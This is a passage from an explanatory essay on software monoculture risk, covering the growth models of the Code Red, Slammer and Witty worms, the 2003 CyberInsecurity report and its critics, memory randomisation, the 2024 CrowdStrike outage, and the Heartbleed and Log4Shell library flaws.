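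Less than eight hours later, Stuart Staniford of the security firm Silicon Defense posted a model of the worm's growth to a mailing list. In the post, *Code-Red* (2001), Staniford called the model "late night, hasty math", but it became the standard description. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) contains the full version.

Let *a* be the proportion of vulnerable machines that have the worm, and let K be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, a proportion *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have it, so each copy infects only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. This gives the logistic equation

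da/dt = K·a(1 − a),

with the solution

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm.

Staniford and his co-authors fitted the model to the scans that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found K to be about 1.8 per hour. The early doubling time is ln 2 / K = 0.693/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes. The worm needs ln(359,999)/1.8, or about 7.1 hours, to grow from one machine to half of 360,000. Just over five of those hours go on infecting the first 10,000 machines, less than 3% of the total. Growing from half to 99% takes only another two and a half hours.

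K depends on how common the flaw is. If each infected machine tries *s* of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses an hour, and N machines are vulnerable, K is about sN/2³². Doubling the number of vulnerable machines therefore doubles the worm's initial growth rate and the number of machines it can eventually reach. Staniford and colleagues expected worm writers to concentrate on widespread, uniform services for both reasons.

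The simple model assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak and that the network never slows down. It implies that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server by about 19:00 UTC. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) pointed out that the number of scans fell during the worm's last five hours, which a logistic curve can't explain. When they added countermeasures and congestion to the model, it fitted the data better and implied that roughly 60% of vulnerable servers were infected by 19:00. The simple model describes the early growth well but doesn't reliably predict the final size.

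### Counting Code Red

The usual figure of 359,000 infected machines comes from *Code-Red*, a study by Moore, Shannon and Brown at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. The group monitored a block containing one in every 256 internet addresses, with almost no real computers in it. The block therefore received little legitimate traffic, but a worm picking addresses at random would soon probe it. The researchers counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two probes to unused addresses in this block or in two smaller ones. They found 359,104 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute.

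This number is much firmer than the guess behind the Morris worm's 6,000, but it counts addresses rather than machines. Many internet providers gave a customer's computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August the researchers saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. The overcount is smaller over a single day. Counting addresses could also miss machines, because several infected machines in an office could share one public address.

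Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June, 23 days before the outbreak. Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, this time with a K of about 0.7, from which Staniford and his co-authors inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. But Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines every day and found that only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. The share rose to 64% only after the worm returned. The direct test is better evidence, because some internet providers blocked the worm's traffic, which would also have lowered K.

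The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, so the researchers suspected that many of the victims were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The server software was switched on automatically, so it had become part of a monoculture without users choosing it.

As with the Morris worm, the vulnerable population was much smaller than the product's user base. Zou and his co-authors cite a survey that found about 6 million IIS servers, while figures in the paper by Staniford's team imply about 3 million. Code Red therefore reached between 6% and 12% of IIS servers. One reason is that it could infect IIS only on Windows 2000.

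Two later worms of 2001 found victims more efficiently. Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent seven out of eight probes to addresses close to its own, where machines were more likely to run the same software. Nimda spread in at least five ways, including through e-mail, shared folders and the back doors left by Code Red II. Many firewalls let e-mail through, so Nimda could enter a company by mail and then attack its internal machines directly.

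### Slammer's ten minutes

Staniford and his co-authors had also warned that worms could spread much faster. In their simulation, a worm that scanned quickly and started with a list of 10,000 likely victims infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes.

Slammer did something similar on 25 January 2003 without a starting list. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier in its database program SQL Server and a smaller version of that program. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

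Slammer spread faster than Code Red because of how the two worms made contact. Code Red had to open a connection and wait up to 21 seconds for an answer. If all 99 tasks waited that long, an infected machine could try only about 4.7 addresses a second, which gives a K of 1.4 per hour, not far below the fitted value. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

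*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the team's first report, gives K as about 7 per minute and the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. These figures don't agree, because a K of 7 per minute means a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the time the worm takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. The same mistake would explain why the report gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. Either way, Slammer grew roughly 200 times as fast as Code Red.

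After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending 55 million probes a second. This traffic used up the capacity of many networks, which slowed the worm's spread.

Slammer was harder to count than Code Red. Because of mistakes in its random number generator, each copy cycled through only part of the address space, and many copies never probed the addresses that researchers were watching. The best record of the first minutes, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, breaks off after two minutes and 40 seconds. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treat this as a minimum.

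Slammer probably infected far fewer machines than Code Red, and it carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic did serious damage. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency call-takers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. In most cases, one or a few infected machines had saturated a link that many others shared, disrupting even machines that lacked the flaw or did not run SQL Server. The worm spread through a monoculture, but much of the harm came through interconnection, so the number of infected machines is a poor measure of that harm.

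The episode was also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Administrators at many sites were blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which relieved the networks but was far too late to prevent infections.

### Witty and the small population

Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm able to reach 75,000 vulnerable machines in ten minutes could still reach them all in under an hour if there were only 20,000, so less popular software was no longer safe. The Witty worm confirmed this on 19 March 2004, when it attacked firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems (ISS), the day after ISS announced the flaw and released a fix. The worm gradually overwrote parts of the hard disk until the machine crashed.

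Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable to the Witty worm, which infected most of them within 45 minutes, according to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004). Shannon and Moore concluded that worms could succeed "even in niches without a software monopoly".

Fast scanning removed most of the delay that uncommon software used to provide. In the logistic model, a worm scanning at Code Red's rate in a population of 12,000 vulnerable machines would have a K of 0.06 per hour and would take six and a half days to spread from one machine to half of them. Administrators could do a great deal in that time. But at the height of the outbreak, Witty's victims each sent an average of 970 packets a second, which raises K to nearly 10 per hour and cuts the doubling time to just over four minutes.

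Witty also spread far faster at the start than random scanning could explain, infecting 110 machines in its first ten seconds. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) used the worm's random numbers to reconstruct the behaviour of individual copies, and traced these 110 machines to a single US military site. The attacker had probably obtained a list of them in advance. Software that is rare on the internet as a whole can still be installed throughout one organisation.

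The small population of vulnerable machines limited the size of the incident. Witty infected about one-thirtieth as many machines as Code Red, although it was more skilfully written than Slammer. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told eWeek that it could have spread as fast as Slammer on a more widespread platform. The count of 12,000 infected machines may be somewhat low. Mikko's *Witty once more* (2004), a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, argues that some machines crashed before anyone could detect them and that others sat behind additional firewalls. But the total would have to be many times higher to approach Code Red's.

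Witty is evidence against the belief that users of uncommon software are safe from worms, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that variety limits how many victims one flaw can have. It also weakens one of Perrow's reasons for optimism, that different firewalls protect machines with the same operating system, because Witty got in through the firewall.

### Worms that people had to open

The mail worms of the same years relied on a common mail program and a person willing to open an attachment, and needed no programming error in the victim's machine. GAO's *Information Security* (1999) describes Melissa, which travelled in Microsoft Word documents and mailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book. Such a worm grows if, on average, more than one in 50 recipients opens it on a suitable machine.

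ILOVEYOU, which appeared on 4 May 2000, lowered that threshold by using Microsoft Outlook to mail itself to everyone in the address book. The message usually came from someone the recipient knew, with an attachment whose name suggested a love letter in a text file. Opening the attachment sent out the copies and also replaced picture and music files with copies of the worm. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million of these messages, compared with 750,000 from Melissa, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000). Unlike Melissa, which had started at a weekend, ILOVEYOU struck on a working day.

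By 8 May, more than 650 sites had reported over 500,000 affected systems to CERT/CC (2000), the response centre founded after the Morris worm. That is more than Code Red's total, but the two counts are hard to compare because this one depends on what sites chose to report and Code Red's on observed probes.

User caution did the most to limit the worm's spread. At the Department of Justice and some other agencies, many messages arrived but few users opened them. But caution did not keep the mail systems running. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million messages, and e-mail in parts of the department was disrupted for up to six days. As in 1988, the incident also hampered the response, because some agencies set their filters to block any message containing "ILOVEYOU" and so blocked warnings about the worm.

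SoBig.F, in the summer of 2003, and MyDoom, in January 2004, set new records for volume. *Throwback Thursday* (Szappanos, 2004) cites the mail-filtering company MessageLabs, which found MyDoom in one of every 12 e-mails at its peak and about 1.2 million copies in the first day, narrowly ahead of SoBig.F. *MyDoom Leads Damaging January Attacks* (Internet News) cites another company, which found MyDoom in one of every six e-mails and SoBig.F in one of every eight. Both companies rank MyDoom first, but their figures for it differ by a factor of two. These figures don't measure how many machines were infected, because one machine can send thousands of messages. Internet News reports an estimate of 450,000 to 500,000 infected computers for MyDoom.

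### Why the great worms became rarer

Owners could have patched their machines before each of the three scanning worms struck, though Witty left them hardly any time.

| Worm | Time since the patch | Machines infected | Time to infect most of them | What limited its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 days | about 359,000 | under 14 hours | Waiting for replies |
| Slammer, January 2003 | about 6 months | at least 75,000 | 10 minutes | Network capacity |
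| Witty, March 2004 | 1 day | about 12,000 | 45 minutes | Network capacity |

Shannon and Moore concluded that it was unrealistic to expect users to watch for security announcements and install every fix themselves. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default and urged users to accept automatic updates. A firewall that rejects unexpected connections stops a random probe even if the program behind the firewall has a flaw.

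An older epidemic model that Zou and colleagues discuss suggests why defaults mattered so much. In this model, owners clean infected machines at a rate of γ per hour, and an outbreak can grow only if K multiplied by the share of vulnerable machines still exposed exceeds γ. With Code Red's K of 1.8 and an average of ten hours to clean a machine (γ = 0.1), the worm dies out only if the exposed share is below 0.1/1.8, or 5.6%, so about 94% of the vulnerable machines would need protection beforehand. After nearly two weeks of publicity following Code Red's July outbreak, only about a third of the owners of infected machines had installed the patch, whereas a default setting can reach nearly everyone who gets the new software.

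Neither measure would stop someone from opening an attachment, and the mail worms faded more gradually. Seltzer (2004) published *The End of the Mass-Mailer Worm Era* in June, but in December *New Spam Tactics and Top Ten Viruses for 2004* (2004) still predicted more mail worms for 2005.

Attackers' motives were changing too. MyDoom left a back door on each machine it infected, and IT Pro's *Fastest-spreading email worm 'MyDoom' turns five* describes it as one of the first fast-spreading mail viruses to build what is now called a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals can use to send spam. Criminals can profit from a hijacked computer only until its owner fixes it, so they have reason to avoid clogging the network. Shannon and Moore already considered botnets more dangerous than worms, because botnets could exploit the same flaws while attracting much less attention, and could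 be given new tasks later. The decline in conspicuous worms after 2004 is therefore weak evidence that fewer machines were infected.

The main exception was Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the Windows flaw it used. It infected millions of machines, many more than Code Red. Later versions also guessed weak passwords on office networks and spread on USB sticks, which let them get past a network's firewall and reach machines that already had the patch. Conficker blocked access to security companies' websites and waited for instructions from a changing list of internet addresses. A coalition of companies and researchers worked to keep its operators from controlling those addresses. The operators did little with Conficker beyond installing spam software and fake antivirus programs on some of the machines in 2009.

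## The 2003 report on Microsoft's monopoly and the dispute over software diversity

After the Morris worm, Eichin and Rochlis compared the variety of computers on the internet to genetic diversity. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) turned the comparison into a method of defence in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. An ecosystem dominated by a few species is more vulnerable to fire and disease, and each vertebrate has its own set of immune defences. Software makers, by contrast, try to make every copy of a program identical, so an attack developed on one machine will probably work on thousands. If attackers had to adapt each intrusion to the individual machine, only the most valuable sites would be worth the effort.

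Forrest and her co-authors wanted every copy of a program to do the same job but to differ in details that the programming language leaves open, such as where the program keeps its data in memory. This did not require people to run different products. To test the idea, they altered a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes of temporary memory, the altered compiler added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding. A known attack on the Linux printing program then failed because the address it needed to overwrite had moved. That attack used the same kind of memory overflow as the Morris worm's attack on *finger*. The two programs they timed ran about as fast as before.

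### The argument of *CyberInsecurity*

Seven security specialists made a more confrontational argument in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published on 24 September 2003, eight months after Slammer. They asked governments to act against the largest software monoculture, Microsoft Windows.

The 2003 report began with the flaws that computers share when they run the same software. One research firm put Windows at 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and another put its market share above 97%, so a flaw in Windows was present in nearly every personal computer.

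The 2003 report then turned to cascade failure, in which an attack spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. It argued that an attack can threaten a whole society only in this way or by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. A government can concentrate money and experts on protecting the unique targets, but not on millions of ordinary computers whose owners know little about security. Spare machines with the same flaw don't help, so the remaining defence is to run different systems, as farmers plant more than one crop.

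Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft's products had unusually many flaws because Microsoft tied its browser, its Office programs and Windows together through complicated, undocumented connections. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Since Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors, they inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is the weakest part of the report, because the figure comes from a rule of thumb rather than a count of flaws. They also misapplied the rule to Internet Explorer. Code that grows by 220% in a year becomes 3.2 times as large and about ten times as complex. That is an increase in complexity of more than 900%, but the report gives 380%. The argument about identical flaws doesn't depend on any of this, because a serious flaw in even a very well written program is present in every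 copy.

The last step was lock-in. People needed Office to exchange documents with other Office users, and Office tied them to Windows, so customers who disliked the risk could not easily leave.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company would only create two monopolies. It called on governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on Linux and the Macintosh with the same features, and to let users sue the company for harm caused by its security flaws. It also proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in government or in any critical industry, which it said "would moot monoculture risk".

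The growth model for scanning worms doesn't support that last claim. Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves both the number a worm can infect and its initial growth rate. A 50% cap would therefore have made the largest worms about half as large, but Slammer's doubling time would only have risen from under ten seconds to under twenty, still much too short for anyone to react. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer later cited a George Mason University study in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines, which is below the proposed cap.

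### The publisher, and Geer's dismissal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Sun, Oracle and AOL, published the report, as Tech Monitor noted. CCIA had supported the American antitrust case against Microsoft and had filed a complaint about Windows XP with the European Commission that February. *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, an Associated Press story (Bridis, 2003), described the report as funded by CCIA. But the report's authors said CCIA had neither paid them nor otherwise funded the work, according to *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003).

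CCIA's interest is a better reason to doubt the report's remedies than to doubt its warning about uniform software. Published interfaces and Office for Linux would have directly helped Microsoft's competitors, whereas security researchers had worried about uniform software since 1988. Peter Gutmann, one of the seven authors, told the NZ Herald that the same problem would exist if everyone used Linux.

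Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that worked for Microsoft, and he lost that job within a day of the report's publication. Both companies denied that Microsoft had asked for his dismissal. An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld (Verton, 2003) that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, told Bridis that other experts had supported the report in private but could not put their names to it.

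CCIA and Microsoft settled in November 2004. Microsoft (2004) announced that it would join the association, which in turn dropped its legal challenges in the United States and Europe. Microsoft paid $19.75 million, according to The Register's *MS rewards reformed critic with $10m* (2004), and $9.75 million of it went to CCIA's president personally.

### The case against mixed systems

Most critics objected to the cost of diversity. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture*, pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design defect. However, a defect would ground the whole of a standardised fleet. Continental Airlines considered diversifying its computers after Slammer disrupted its operations, but would have needed specialised staff for each system, its head of information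 security told eWeek in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An analyst at the research firm Gartner said that diversity made the cost of ownership "skyrocket", although the article gives no figure to compare with the cost of an outage.

RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two systems has to watch for flaws in both, and argued that patching and careful configuration could already reduce the risk of a mass failure.

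Others doubted that there were enough alternatives. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but thought it next to impossible to find more than three. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports a debate with Geer in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, went further. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the internet's machines and still slowed the network, so Charney concluded that useful diversity would require millions of operating systems. This is a good argument about Slammer's traffic, which harmed machines whatever software they ran, but a weaker one about worms that damage the machines they infect, since those do more harm the more machines they can enter.

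Attackers can also write attacks for more than one platform. The Morris worm carried versions for two kinds of computer, and Nimda combined several ways of spreading. But each additional platform requires another working attack, so variety at least makes attackers do more work.

### Three kinds of attack

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University (not Bruce Schneier) argued that the conventional fear of monocultures was too simple. Their argument grew out of the 2007 Air Force workshop, whose report divides attacks into three classes.

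*Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes in a machine's setup. Uniformity helps defend against them because experts can set up the single configuration. *Technology attacks* exploit errors in the software itself, and uniformity makes them worse because every machine has the same error. *Trust attacks* exploit the way machines in the same group accept one another's requests. Variety makes these worse because an intruder who breaks into the weakest kind of machine can use it to reach all the others.

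A simple example shows how much depends on trust. Suppose each operating system has an independent 10% chance each year of a successful technology attack, and a successful attack takes over every machine running that system.

| Operating systems in one firm | Chance that some machines fall | Chance that every system falls separately | Chance of losing everything if one machine opens the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
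| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 1% | 19% |
| Ten | 65% | practically zero | 65% |

The average share of machines that fall to direct attack is 10% in every row. A firm that mainly needs some machines to keep working does better with two systems than with one, but a firm with secrets that an intruder could reach from any machine does worse with two unless it also limits trust between its machines.

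The workshop backed the Air Force's uniform desktops because its members believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind. But Schneider acknowledged in the report that they had no data on how common each kind was, though they thought the National Security Agency might have some. They also expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds once uniform, well-configured machines had removed the easy targets.

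Bruce Schneier had come to a similar position. In 2006 he told eWeek that the danger had grown since the report he co-wrote, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument against monoculture. First, as Perrow also argued, computers with the same operating system have different defences. Schneier thought this helped explain why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise. Third, two systems are little better than one, whereas South American farmers protect their potato crop with hundreds of varieties. He still called monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

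The objections about cost and trust apply mainly to variety inside one organisation. If half of a city's hospitals run one system and half run another, no hospital pays for two sets of experts, and a flaw in one system leaves half the hospitals unaffected. But no individual hospital is safer, so none has much reason to choose the less popular system for the city's sake. Each hospital also has a reason to choose whatever its suppliers and partners use.

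### Random memory layout

The industry settled on a compromise close to what Forrest and her co-authors had proposed. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would include *address space layout randomisation*, which places important code and data at unpredictable positions in memory. Linux and other systems adopted the same technique. This is a form of *artificial diversity*, in which everyone uses the same product but the copies differ in ways that affect attackers and not users.

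Many attacks that overflow a program's memory need the address of some piece of code, and a wrong address usually crashes the program. If each system places that code at random in one of 256 equally likely positions, a worm that always uses the same address takes over only about one in 256 of the vulnerable machines it finds. Its initial growth rate falls by the same factor. This would have lengthened Code Red's early doubling time from 23 minutes to about four days, long enough for many administrators to respond.

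Randomisation only makes a break-in less likely, however. If the program restarts with a new layout after each crash, an attacker who keeps trying the same machine has a 63% chance of getting in within 256 attempts (1 − (255/256)^256). An attacker who can read part of the machine's memory may not need to guess. Failed attempts still crash programs, so the technique often replaces a break-in with an outage. Schneider's workshop report warned that this was a bad trade-off for a military force that needs its computers during combat. In Vista, randomisation also covered the operating system before it covered most of the applications that ran on it.

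Memory layout is only a small part of what programs have in common. Randomising it doesn't change what a program does, so it gives no protection against a guessed password, a user who opens a malicious attachment, or a mistake in the program's logic. Forrest and colleagues made this point in 1997. Randomisation also gives no protection against a faulty official update, because each machine accepts the update as legitimate and carries out the same wrong instructions, wherever they are in memory. The N-version experiments found that separately written programs fail on partly different inputs, whereas randomised copies share every mistake in the original's logic.

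Geer told eWeek that Microsoft's plans for Vista were "total vindication". The plans confirmed his view that identical copies of software were dangerous, but not his view that breaking Microsoft's dominance was the only cure. Windows still had 97% of the desktop market. The Department of Homeland Security still used it, although the department's chief information officer had faced questions in Congress about monoculture ten days after the report.

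### The argument after July 2024

The dispute returned after the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A week later, Geer wrote that there was nothing new to say about the outage and that cascade failures would continue as long as any technology could become universal. *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and Digital Monoculture* (2024), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called for stricter antitrust enforcement and for rules that let customers combine products from different suppliers. The trade group NetChoice renewed the charge of a "Microsoft monoculture", this time about the US government's dependence on the company.

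EFF's best evidence is a comparison with an April 2024 CrowdStrike update that disrupted computers running two versions of Linux, Debian and Rocky Linux. Hardly anyone noticed, because few customers used CrowdStrike on those systems. CrowdStrike made a similar kind of mistake twice within months, and the number of machines exposed accounts for much of the difference in scale.

The remedies proposed in 2003 fit the outage less well. CrowdStrike had 18.5% of the market for its kind of security software in 2023, according to figures in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, so a 50% cap would not have affected it. A cap on Windows might have roughly halved crashes in the industries it covered, because the July fault did not affect other operating systems.

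Requiring Microsoft to open its system to competitors could even create a risk. The Internet Governance Project (2024) argued that mandated interoperability was the trade-off underlying the incident. Outside security products can compete with Microsoft's own only if they have deep access to Windows, but that access lets a faulty product stop the whole machine. An operating system that shuts these products out is safer from their mistakes, but it also gives its maker more control, which the 2003 report had warned against.

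Roslyn Layton defended concentration on the economics site ProMarket, arguing that large security companies stop attacks every day and that more suppliers could mean more frequent faults. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) disagreed with her about markets, arguing that they reward companies for cutting the slack that would contain a failure. Both articles favour releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines that later crashed, and had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release keeps the software uniform in the long run but prevents every machine from changing at once. It works only against faults that show up before the next stage, and it delays urgent security fixes.

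### Measuring concentration

In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue that concentration affects the threat, the number of weaknesses and the damage from each attack, and they call for better measurement. The available figures are mostly market shares. EFF reports that three companies control half the market for the kind of security software CrowdStrike sells, and Just Security reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2024.

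There is no accepted threshold at which such shares amount to a monoculture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* describes the usual test as "we know it when I see it". The center ran an exercise in which a team playing Chinese state hackers attacked two fictional American agencies with different degrees of uniformity. It then asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to define how organisations should measure the risk.

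One possible measure of monoculture is the sum of the squared market shares, which economists already use to judge mergers. It equals the chance that two machines picked at random run the same product. The sum is at least 0.94 when one system has 97% of the market, 0.5 for two equal rivals, and 0.1 for ten. Any measure based on products can overstate the exposure to a particular flaw. Code Red, for example, could infect only a minority of the servers running Microsoft's web software. Such a measure can also understate the exposure, because competing products often contain the same outside code, which market shares don't reflect.

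## Flaws in widely used libraries, from Heartbleed to Log4Shell and after

Competing products share code because programmers rarely write everything themselves. A *library* is ready-made code for a common job, such as encrypting a connection or reading a picture file. The libraries a program needs to run are its *dependencies*, and most libraries have dependencies of their own. Suppose a company builds a payroll program with a library for making web pages. That library uses another to handle errors, which uses a third to write messages to a file. The third library is an *indirect dependency* of the payroll program. It runs on every customer's machine, although the company never chose it and may not know it is there.

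Many of the most popular libraries are *open source*, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code for free. Their maintainers usually have no list of users, so they can't warn each user about a flaw.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts internet connections. In 2014 the two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, both used it, and so did the rival mail programs Sendmail, Postfix and Exim. An organisation that ran Apache on half its machines and Nginx on the rest for variety would usually still have had OpenSSL on all of them.

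On 7 April 2014 OpenSSL's developers announced a flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, in a function that checks whether the other end of a connection is still there. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes and state a length of about 64,000 bytes, and the server would return the message followed by whatever came next in its memory. That might include passwords, or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The flaw in *finger* that the Morris worm exploited was also a missing length check, but it let an attacker overwrite memory, while Heartbleed only exposed memory to reading.

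Many sites installed the fix before anyone could count them, so Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated how many had originally been vulnerable. Among the million most popular websites, they put the share at between 24% and about 55% of those that offered encryption. Two days after the announcement, 60% of these sites still supported the heartbeat function, and 91% of those ran on web servers known to be vulnerable. The upper limit assumes that all of the sites in that 91% had started with the flaw (0.60 × 0.91). For the lower limit, the researchers counted only sites with other features that had arrived in the same version of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had the flaw. One of the groups that discovered Heartbleed had suggested 66%, the combined market share of Apache and Nginx. That was probably too high, because some sites ran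 older versions of OpenSSL or had turned the function off.

The biggest sites patched quickly. All but five of the top 100 were safe after 22 hours, and all of them after 48. Of the encrypted sites among the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after nearly two months. Many of the other vulnerable machines were printers, firewalls, security cameras and similar devices, whose owners often had no way to patch them at the time.

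Concentration also helped the repair. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting companies or cloud providers, contained more than half of the vulnerable web servers. When several of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the share of all encrypted web servers with the flaw fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

Three weeks after the announcement of Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues e-mailed a random half of the network operators who still had vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of those e-mailed had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Most often, they said they didn't directly control the vulnerable machines or that their own scans must have missed them.

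A patch stopped further leaks but did nothing about keys that attackers might already have. For that, a site needed a new private key and a new certificate, the electronic document that confirms the key belongs to the site. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key, which made the new certificate useless. These sites had been slow to patch, so the 10% doesn't represent all popular sites. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* found that owners had yet to reissue over 73% of vulnerable certificates after three weeks.

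### Who maintained OpenSSL

Eleven developers gave much of their time to OpenSSL, but only one worked on it full time, according to MIT Technology Review. The foundation that raised money for the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours a year to look after more than half a million lines of code.

The calculation leaves out the foundation's consulting income, which had never reached $1 million in a year. But Steve Marquess, the foundation's fundraiser, explained in an essay carried by Zeus News that clients nearly always paid for particular features and hardly ever for maintenance or code review. Signed contracts worth about $100,000 were waiting because no qualified developer had time for them. In the week before he wrote, the publicity had brought in about 200 donations totaling $9,000. Marquess wanted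 at least six full-time developers.

The OpenSSL team might have missed this flaw even with more money. The programmer who introduced it had helped write the specification for the heartbeat function, and the team had reviewed his code. Companies and governments with far greater resources then used the code for two years without reporting a problem. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have found the flaw, but one had already missed it, so the project would have needed a more thorough one.

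After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid two of OpenSSL's main developers and arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years. It also gave grants to OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, and to NTP, which keeps computers' clocks correct. ACM Queue objected that the money came only after a disaster and did not solve the wider problem.

### Log4Shell

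The next flaw on this scale was in Log4j, another volunteer-maintained library. Java programs use it to record events so that people can later find out what happened. If a login fails, for example, the program might log the user name that the person typed.

Besides copying such text into the log, Log4j searched it for expressions in a special format and replaced each one with a value. From 2013, one kind of expression made Log4j fetch the value from a directory on another computer, and the reply could include Java code for the program to run. The expression contained the other computer's address, and Log4j didn't check whether the server's owner trusted that computer. An attacker without a valid password could therefore type into the user name box an expression containing the address of a machine they controlled, and the server would fetch and run their code.

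Heartbleed was a programming mistake, whereas Log4Shell came from a feature that worked as its author intended but was dangerous when it handled text from a stranger. The developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, that automated security tests would not have caught the flaw. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Board concluded that a focused review by an expert could have caught it in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one.

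An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Because the Log4j team worked on its code in public, anyone could see the repair in progress before the official update of 10 December. Word of the flaw spread on 9 December, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers then found further flaws in Log4j, and the team had to release four updates in less than three weeks.

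Google (2021) first reported that 35,863 Java packages, more than 8% of the main public collection, depended on Log4j. That count included packages that used only a harmless part of Log4j, and Google later corrected it to over 17,000, or about 4%. The average flaw affects 2% of packages, and the median flaw affects less than 0.1%. Neither count measures how many computers had the Log4j flaw, since one package may run on millions of machines and another on none.

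In more than 80% of the packages in the first, wider count, Log4j was an indirect dependency. According to Google, it was five levels down in the majority and nine levels down in some. This slows repair because a Java package usually specifies the exact version of each library it uses. The maintainer at the deepest level must release an update, then the next maintainer must adopt it, and so on up the chain. If each of five maintainers has a 90% chance of passing on the repair, it reaches the top only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The maker of the final product can skip the chain by specifying the repaired version directly, but only after discovering that the product contains Log4j.

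Packages for JavaScript, the main language of web pages, often accept any newer version of a library, so fixes spread quickly. The same practice spreads new faults, including any that an attacker has planted, as in the XZ backdoor of 2024.

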